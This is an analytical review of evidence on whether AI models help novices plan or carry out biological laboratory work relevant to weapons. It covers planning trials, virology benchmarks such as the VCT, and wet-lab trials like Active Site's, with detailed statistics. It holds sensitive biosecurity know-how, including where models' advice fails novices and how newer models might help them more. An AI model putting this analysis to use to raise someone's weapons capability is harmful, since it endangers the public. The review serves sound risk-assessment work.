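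Anthropic's later judgments are less reassuring, at least about skilled groups. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says it thinks the model without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced actors. It also says its judgment about help with entirely new weapons was much less clear than for earlier models. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside researchers examined the company's reasoning about the next version and urged it to run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

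In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI published its *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes a trial of 20 people with no scientific or technical education and no more than an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam, the company's new open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. The other ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model from China. All 20 had five hours to write a plan for a laboratory procedure, with no help except from their assigned model. An expert then marked each plan against 14 criteria, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence before it failed.

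The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the group's average would have been 1.1.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, and it used the result as one input to its decision to release Beam. The data don't establish that conclusion. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can compare Beam with Kimi K3 but can't show how much either adds to a search engine. The person who scored 56 also matters more than the average, because a risk from novices would come mainly from the few who do unusually well. With one high scorer among ten people, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of high scorers runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The report itself calls the estimates uncertain and the result not statistically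 significant.

### From a graded plan to a chance of success

Anthropic's figure of 2.53 compares scores for written plans, so it would be a mistake to use it in the formula P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ as the factor by which AI multiplies the chance of success at a stage. A rubric gives marks for each correct part of a plan, even if an error in another part would make the whole plan fail.

Suppose a rubric covers ten steps, each worth ten points, and the project fails if any step is wrong. Someone who gets three steps right scores 30% and someone who gets eight right scores 80%, but both plans fail. A third person who gets all ten right scores only 20 points more than the second, and that plan could work. The size of a rise in scores therefore may not show how much the chance of success has changed. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, the average score with Opus 4 was 63%, and every participant still made a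 critical failure.

Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem. In OpenAI's trial, people who missed an early step got no marks for the more advanced steps that depended on it. Anthropic's count of critical failures is more informative than a percentage because it shows whether any plan would have worked. If every critical failure is fatal, a plan with two of them is no more useful as written than a plan with ten, so a falling count is mainly evidence that the models are improving.

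The absence of workable plans is also weak evidence because the groups were so small. If all ten people in a group fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A larger trial might find a few plans without critical failures, and it might also find some in the internet-only group.

Graders can also give AI-assisted answers higher marks for being longer. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 gave longer answers with more relevant details, and suggested that people with only the internet may have found the same details but not recorded them. Part of the measured gain in completeness could therefore come from people writing down more of what they found. Blind grading doesn't solve this, because the longer answer scores higher even when graders don't know who wrote it.

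Even a perfect score would not mean the plan would work in practice. Anthropic says the procedure in its 2026 protocol trial remains difficult for experts who have a flawless protocol. In its 2025 card, Anthropic calls written trials much weaker stand-ins for real situations, where tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence also matter. The paid volunteers in these trials had a deadline and no reason to continue after it. A real attacker might work for months, and nobody knows whether the gap between attackers with and without AI would grow or shrink over that time.

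In every trial except RAND's, a company was testing a model it had built and wanted to release. The companies usually hired outsiders to grade the results, which is a safeguard against biased grading. But the developer still chose the task, the comparison group, what result would count as concerning, and how much detail to publish. A low result makes a release easier to justify, so Reflection AI's finding that its own model was less helpful than a competitor's deserves more scrutiny than Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 might be dangerous.

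Outsiders can't easily check either result. OpenAI withheld most of its tasks and rubrics, and Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results, because publishing them could help an attacker. Independent researchers also need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model without its safeguards, but not to test an open-weight model. An independent repeat of the Beam trial, with an internet-only group and many more participants, would therefore be easier to arrange than a repeat of Anthropic's.

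### How much is known about each stage

None of these trials measures acquisition alone, in the narrow sense of obtaining what an effort needs. Anthropic's 2025 trial comes closest by name, but the company uses "acquisition" to mean coming to possess a weapon, which includes making it. The system card describes the trial as a test of whether models help people write an end-to-end plan for synthesis. The gain of 2.53 times therefore covers both acquisition and production, and the published scores don't separate the two. OpenAI set a separate acquisition task, but its published example also includes production.

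Release planning has even less evidence behind it.

| Trial | What participants wrote | Separate result for release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2023 models | A whole attack plan | No, only a broader score for operations |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Answers to five separate tasks | Yes, one of the five tasks |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 models | A plan for obtaining and making a weapon | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, first trial | A laboratory protocol | Release not covered |
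| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, second trial | A plan for a catastrophic agent | No |
| Reflection AI, Beam and Kimi K3 | A laboratory plan | Release not covered |

Only the two oldest trials report separate figures. In RAND's trial, teams with chatbots averaged 3.38 for operational feasibility, and internet-only teams averaged 3.06. For biological feasibility, the chatbot teams averaged 3.38 and the internet-only teams 4.13. The operational gain came entirely from the teams with chatbot A, which scored 3.94. Chance could easily have produced this pattern, and the chat logs gave no clear sign that the better operational ideas came from the chatbot, though the pattern might mean that AI helped with operations and not with biology. The operational score also covers much more than release.

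OpenAI's release task is the most direct public test, with about 25 people in each of its four groups. GPT-4 made no statistically significant difference for experts or students. Both trials used 2023 models, so they are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

Other assessments cover release without reporting on it separately. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to assess the model's help with the whole effort, from the first idea to dissemination. The median overall rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model gave specific information and saved meaningful time. The overall verdict in the Amazon-led trial by Gupta and colleagues isn't specific to one stage either, since a large improvement at any stage could be enough to determine it.

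Developers may have good reasons for this silence. Graders can mark laboratory answers against a published procedure, but a release plan has no agreed answer, and detailed results could show attackers where AI is most useful. Still, the lack of published evidence doesn't show that AI gives no help. Since 2023, language models have become much better at the kind of desk work that release planning requires. Analysts have no recent public measurement from which to estimate how much current AI raises the chance of success at this stage.

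## What does AI know about laboratory work, and can beginners use it?

Researchers have published much more about production than about acquisition or release planning, and much of their evidence comes from tests in which nobody enters a laboratory. These tests compare an AI system's score with experts' scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, a model first outscored the typical virologist in early 2024, and by 2026 the best models had outscored every virologist who took the test. Beginners can use some but not all of this knowledge. In the main study so far, people with AI did much better than people with only the internet, but often worse than the AI alone.

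### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory, and 221 include an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The questions cover techniques that scientists use every day, and SecureBio left out a small amount of material that it considered too hazardous.

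Each question has between four and ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. The marking is strict:

score = questions with exactly the right set of statements ÷ all questions

One wrong choice or omission makes the whole answer wrong, so a test-taker who knows a good deal can still score low. Suppose a question has seven statements and a test-taker has an 80% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. They would get the whole question right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). With a 90% chance per statement, they would get it right 48% of the time (0.9⁷), and with random guessing, less than 1%.

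The virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. SecureBio gave each of them only questions in their stated specialities. According to Zhang et al., the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered.

The right answer to each question is whatever a few virologists agreed on, so the test measures agreement with an expert consensus. SecureBio thinks this explains the result, because individual virologists were worse at finding the consensus than the team had expected, while the models had trained on text from the whole field. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask colleagues, but the rules forbade this, so the 22.1% describes one virologist working alone. A whole laboratory would probably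 do better. But a beginner working in secret has no colleagues to ask, and the model could stand in for both the individual expert and the group.

### Scores in 2026

The o3 score is now well behind the best. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled in that time. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert who had taken the VCT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, both from September, report slightly higher scores still.

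| Who took the test | Score on the VCT |
|---|---|
| Virologists, within their specialities | 22.1% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 55.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 58% |

Differences of a few points between models mean little. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the VCT, Claude Mythos 5 went from three points behind Claude Opus 5 to four points ahead of it.

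Refusals also complicate the scores, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. OpenAI therefore gives a second figure that counts every refusal as correct, which raises Astra's VCT score to 63.1%. On another OpenAI test, made up of 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as correct. The experts' most common answers scored 80%, so whether Astra beat the experts depends on how refusals are counted.

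Open-weight models have much of the same knowledge. Reflection AI tested thirteen of them, including its own Beam, on the 107 text-only questions of a newer version of the VCT. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for experts.

Models aren't ahead on every test, though. In a set of 108 questions from OpenAI, the model has to say how to fix a serious error deliberately introduced into a commonly published laboratory procedure. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as right. A strong score has to match that of an expert at the 80th percentile, which is 54% on this test. On 156 similar questions about procedures that aren't available online, Astra scored 48.4%, above the equivalent expert mark of 36.4%. The opposite result would be easier to explain, since training data is more likely to include the published procedures. The expert marks come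 from only 19 and 12 people, so who they were may partly explain the result.

### Protocols and troubleshooting in the UK government's tests

A list of statements helps the model a lot, because the list includes the right answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also uses open-ended questions and asks for complete protocols, or step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025.

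People with doctorates scored 38% on open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to about 61%. In late 2024 the institute saw the first models write feasible protocols. Language models marked the protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that an essential component was missing. An AI marker could easily approve a protocol that reads well but doesn't work, so the institute also checked a selection of the protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible.

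The institute then measured uplift by having people without a scientific background write protocols for a virology procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). *Odds* are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio isn't the same as a ratio of success rates. An odds ratio of 4.7 could mean that the success rate was 5% with the internet alone and 20% with AI, or 50% and 82%. The institute doesn't report the success rates, so readers can't tell whether feasible protocols from non-experts are now common or still rare. Even so, the finding is more worrying than Anthropic's 2026 protocol trial, where every protocol written by a biologist had at least two critical failures, though the two trials used different procedures and scored the protocols differently.

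Every leading model the institute tests now beats experts at troubleshooting from a written description. The best score a little above 80%, compared with 44% for the experts. Models took longer to catch up on questions that include pictures. The institute wrote a set of these questions to imitate a novice who sends a photograph of what happened when they tried to follow a protocol. Until recently, the models' answers were far worse than the advice of a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory. In mid-2025, models outperformed the experts on these questions for the first time. This matters more for novices than another few points on a text-only test, because someone who doesn't know what to look for can send a photograph more easily than they can write a good description.

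The institute also reports that novices with access to a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. This doesn't show that using the model caused their success, because persistent people may both ask more questions and finish more tasks, and people who give up early stop asking.

### Novices with AI against novices with the internet

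The study by Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, is the fullest public test of what beginners can do with this knowledge. It had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks, including the VCT. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds spent two months on the written and multiple-choice sets, each using AI for some tasks and only the internet for others. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on the long problem-solving and coding tasks. Most did a single task, with or without AI, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

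Earlier trials usually gave people one model. In this trial, the AI group could compare answers from several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is another odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

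The ratio is so large partly because the internet group scored so low. On the VCT that was partly by design, since SecureBio had removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which was all the internet group could do. On a random sample of questions that come up in a laboratory, the internet group would probably do better and the ratio would be smaller. The strict marking also keeps scores down, but it doesn't explain the gap between the groups. When Zhang and colleagues counted how many choices each person would have had to change to reach the right answer, the AI group was still closer throughout.

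Novices with AI outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar set of questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with AI, while experts scored 31.0%. The exception was a test of general molecular biology, where novices with AI scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%.

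These results don't show that AI turns a beginner into a virologist. The experts had at most half an hour for each question, while the novices had ample time, and nobody measured how well the experts would have done with AI. A virologist also knows many things that the questions presuppose. The written test results come from just ten people, and some of the participants had experience testing language models, which most beginners lack.

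AI made no clear difference on one set, a long virology design problem. The internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a gap that could be chance. Both groups had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because the hard part would have been finding the paper and knowing that it mattered. The set was also flawed because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If Zhang and colleagues are right, much of AI's value to a novice comes from finding information, and people who already have a good source gain less.

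### Why the models often did better alone

Zhang and colleagues also gave the tests to the models alone. On most test sets that allowed a comparison, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who could consult it.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench, on biology research skills | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
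| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on expert-level problems | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

People did clearly better than the models on Humanity's Last Exam, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful for loosely structured problems. But a few participants had found the exact questions online, and the team stopped collecting data for this test early, which may partly explain the exception.

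On the other tests, novices would usually have scored higher if they had copied the question into the best model and accepted its answer. But about 83% tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Checking only helps if the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and a novice who can't tell which answers are right keeps 60 and replaces the other 40 with their own. About 30 of the 60 will be correct. If the novice's own answers are right 5% of the time, which is roughly what the internet group managed, the replacements add two more, for a total of about 32, compared with the model's 50. In the study, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but this is a correlation, and they may have differed in other ways.

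The participants also misjudged their own answers and what helped them. Those who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. When asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts and 12% chose finding errors. Yet the analysis of their answers suggests that correcting major errors raised scores more than explanations did.

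In a real project, the user also has to know what to ask, whereas an expert has already chosen the relevant details in a benchmark question. SecureBio accepts that asking such a detailed question takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the point where an expert's advice becomes necessary. Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos 5.1 suggests that this is difficult. Staff with scientific training found they needed their own subject knowledge to phrase requests that produced useful answers. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who didn't tended to carry the errors forward.

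Reflection AI's results show how wide the gap between benchmark scores and novices' performance can be. Beam scored 61% on the pathogen test, the highest of the thirteen open-weight models and about twice the experts' 31%, and Kimi K3 scored 60%. Yet most of the novices who used either model in the company's planning trial scored zero. Refusals may explain some of the low scores, and writing a plan from nothing is much harder than choosing from a list. Even so, a prediction of the novices' results based on the benchmark scores would have been badly wrong, and forecasts of risk that use such scores as a stand-in for uplift could be wrong for the same reason.

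### If models become easier to use

The gap between models' performance and their users' performance can shrink without any new biological knowledge. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI would have roughly doubled their score by relying on the best model. A product that prompted the user for missing details, or automatically resolved conflicts between different models' answers, might achieve much of that gain. A trial of people using today's chatbots can therefore understate the uplift from a later product built on the same model.

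Skill in using AI may have a similar effect. Anthropic paired five PhD biologists with language-model specialists for an exercise on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams had an expert in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from which kind of team, and the best general team outscored one of the expert teams on every measure. The exercise can't show how much the AI specialists contributed, because every team had one, and it included no novices.

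Agents can help novices more, because they can make many of the decisions that novices get wrong. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that models could retrieve the pieces for a biological design task but struggled to put them together in the right order. By September 2026, agents were completing demanding work of a related kind. OpenAI reports that SecureBio asked agents to rebuild specialised biological AI models from the published papers, and that a version of GPT-6 Astra with its refusals removed reached 83% of the published performance. The previous model had reached 69% on the same six tasks.

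For desk work, the scores of models working alone are becoming a better guide to what a novice could obtain, while the scores of novices using chatbots are becoming a worse one. This applies much less to laboratory work, where the user still has to handle the equipment and notice when something looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested only digital tasks. Measuring AI's effect on physical work requires an experiment like the one the research organisation Active Site ran with novices in a real laboratory.

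## Does AI help beginners succeed in a real laboratory?

In the largest test so far, beginners with AI models from mid-2025 completed the main laboratory tasks about as rarely as beginners with only the internet. Both groups did so badly that the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A later analysis of notebooks and chat logs suggests that wrong advice from the models held some participants back. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the stronger models of 2026.

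In a *wet-lab trial*, people do physical laboratory work with or without AI. These trials are much rarer than planning trials because they need a laboratory, safety staff and weeks of participants' time.

### How the Active Site trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from a biological science, so many of them fit the group Anthropic says it worries about, people with a basic background in science.

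An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could switch between the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, without the safety filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The group also gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the end of the study. The organisers blocked AI tools, including AI search summaries, for the internet group, and blocked email and messaging for everyone. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were assigned to a group.

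The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid as a warm-up, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Hong and colleagues call the middle three the core tasks because together they model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers chose harmless, unrelated materials so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous.

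Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try as many times as they liked. Two couriers who took no part in the assessment shuffled the samples from both groups, so the scientists who measured the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

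### What the participants achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). Active Site also gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
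| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Its success rate was also higher, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (80% against 63%) and significant (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for this, and this last result would not have been significant if they had divided the usual 5% threshold by four.

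The AI group's lead in producing the virus partly reflects its lead in growing cells, because participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus task. Among those who succeeded with cells, about 26% of the AI group and 21% of the internet group produced the virus. That gap is much smaller in relative terms than the one among all participants, which was 18% against 12%.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the last step of DNA assembly. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a lead at one step tends to carry over to the next. In a statistical model of how far people got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and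 96%, depending on the task. So AI probably helped beginners get further into the work, even though it didn't help more of them finish.

People who succeeded at one hard task also tended to succeed at another. Across the two groups, nine people both assembled DNA and produced the virus, compared with about four expected if success at the two tasks had been unrelated. This is partly because 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and only four of them succeeded even at growing cells. Ability and persistence probably explain some of the remaining difference. Multiplying the group's average success rates would therefore have given a chance of completing the sequence well below the true one.

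### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect"

A trial's *statistical power* is the chance that it will produce a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Power depends on how many people take part and how many of them succeed. If almost everyone fails in both groups, the comparison depends on the few who succeed, however many enrolled.

Active Site's organisers expected many more successes. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Their estimate for growing cells was nearly right in the internet group. But they expected 58.5% of that group to assemble DNA and 42% to produce the virus, and only 18% and 12% did.

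Because there were so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had raised the success rate on the core tasks from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12.3% (an odds ratio of 2). If AI had raised it to about 17.4% (an odds ratio of 3), the chance would have been 73%.

With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. Active Site itself points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the comparison. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have been ahead, with 7.8% finishing.

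The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. If AI had raised the completion rate to the 40% in the organisers' plan, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four, a difference that would have been obvious.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues decided to combine all five tasks in one statistical model, which makes this weaker evidence than the analysis they had registered in advance. The model allows AI's effect to differ between tasks but assumes that the effects are related, so results from tasks that many people completed help to estimate the effect on tasks that few completed. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

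The figure of 1.42 applies to one task. For the whole core sequence, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate is above 1, even though the AI group did slightly worse on the sequence, because the model also takes into account the group's better results on other tasks. This assumes that the effects across tasks are related. If that assumption is doubtful, the raw comparison deserves more weight, and it is consistent with a ratio anywhere between 0.24 and 2.62. Neither result shows that mid-2025 AI models made beginners many times more capable in the laboratory, or that the models were useless.

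### Two smaller pilots

The earlier wet-lab trials had far less statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, on a three-day task with harmless bacteria. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

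On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. A final laboratory test confirmed the intended product for only three people with AI and two without it.

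An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so these numbers don't measure what beginners can do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task didn't separate the groups well, because most people could finish it without AI.

Their observations were more informative than the scores. In earlier sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Many of them also found the voice and video distracting and went back to reading text. The o1 model didn't have the red-button problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

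Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that future studies should record in detail how people use AI and what mistakes they make, rather than aim for statistical significance. They are right that such records are valuable, but showing how many beginners fail at harder tasks without AI took a large comparison group, and ten people would have been too few.

In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out fairly basic laboratory procedures. Anthropic found no sign that AI helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet, which left little room for AI to improve the results. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many people had suggested.

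The Active Site results support that for some kinds of work but not others. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although growing cells depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether they are healthy. Most participants failed at the other two core tasks.

Anthropic helped fund the Active Site trial through the Frontier Model Forum, so AI developers had a stake in this evidence too. The Forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. The organisers registered their main analysis in advance, which made it hard to choose a convenient result afterwards.

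### What forecasters expected

Most experts expected AI to help more than it did. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

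The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% without AI and 16% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. Their medians imply the smallest relative benefit from AI, a factor of about 1.3, so their main mistake was to overestimate beginners rather than AI. There were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

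Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

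This is a small change given that the result surprised so many of them. It makes sense if they thought most of the risk came from accidents or from people with more training, because the trial provides little evidence about either.

If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. In their view, a fivefold difference in completion rates would roughly double the overall risk.

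The forecasters didn't expect to see such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Those numbers may be too low. The forecasters had just learned that they had been too optimistic about AI, and Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expect. The forecasters also made these predictions before anyone had worked out why the AI group had failed.

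### Why the AI group didn't do better

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day and used AI more than any single website, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a procedure conveys some kinds of tacit knowledge better than reading about it.

Between the second week and the last, participants with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard work.

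Forty per cent of the AI group never sent a model a picture, although by then models could interpret laboratory photographs fairly well. But people who used AI more, or who sent more pictures, were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, found that heavier users did better. The Active Site estimate is too imprecise to show whether heavier use helped, since the odds ratio was 1.39 with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73.

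The models were also often wrong, particularly about assembling DNA. Participants did part of that task on a computer, deciding which components to combine and by what method. Hong and colleagues found that participants with AI made their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

### The mistakes made on a computer

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a closer look at this task, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026). The team used the trial's data, notebooks and chat logs to reconstruct what each person in the AI group had done.

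In the original analysis, most of these people appeared to have failed at the manual work. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the trial's records listed 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people successfully assembled the DNA. If 56 people began the manual work with a sound plan, only 21% carried it out, and a lack of practical skill would be the obvious explanation.

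But many of those 56 had asked for several components that included the right ones, which doesn't show that they knew which to use. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had combined the wrong components, and another four had chosen the right components but the wrong method.

| People in the AI group | Original count | Recount |
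|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Began the manual work with a workable approach | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable approach | 21% | 41% |

The other 31 could not have succeeded on that attempt, however good their manual skills were. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 41% did. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the manual step "could be as high as" 41%, because nobody can know how the other 31 would have done with a workable approach.

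The people who made the wrong choices on the computer would probably have done worse in the laboratory. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful, and in the trial, people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another. The true rate for the whole group is therefore probably below 41%, though it could be well above 21%.

This changes what the trial shows about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues offered two explanations for the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its usefulness in the laboratory. The benchmarks might overstate how much of the models' ability novices can use, or the participants might not have known how to use the models well. Rodriguez and colleagues add a simpler explanation, that the models often gave wrong advice. Better software can fix that problem without any improvement in users' manual skills.

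The recount covers only one of the five tasks and only the AI group, so it can't show whether people with only the internet made the same mistakes more or less often. It also classifies people by their last attempt, and some may have abandoned a better approach earlier.

### Why newer models might help more

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and they handle badly written prompts better. The second improvement could be just as important, because novices often don't know which details to include.

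If all 60 people who requested materials had started the manual work with a workable approach, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have assembled the DNA, or 32% instead of 16%. This rough estimate is generous because it assumes that the people who chose wrongly were as good at the manual work as those who chose correctly.

The effect on the whole core sequence would be smaller than that calculation might suggest, because only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus. Even if better advice had let everyone assemble the DNA, at most 14 people (18%) could have completed all three core tasks, unless the advice also helped more people produce the virus. An increase from 5% to 18% would still be large.

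The team tested the newer models' answers but did not measure uplift from them. An answer helps only if the person asks for it, believes it and can carry it out. In the planning and benchmark studies, novices using a model often did worse than the model alone, and in a laboratory they also have to do the manual work. The reanalysis gives good reason to expect that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but no reliable estimate of how much more.

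### What the trial left out

The completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6% are not estimates of how likely a beginner is to make a biological weapon, because Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory, the materials and safety training. A person working in secret would have to arrange these, and the trial can't show whether AI would help with that. The organisers also simplified the DNA task.

Participants also didn't have to join the tasks together. They could complete the core sequence by passing three separate tests, and the organisers supplied what the virus task needed, so a participant's own DNA didn't have to work in the next stage. In a real project, a small flaw in the result of one stage can ruin the next. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that their successful participants could set up a laboratory or carry out a complete project. People disagree about how much the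 parts left out of the study protect the public.

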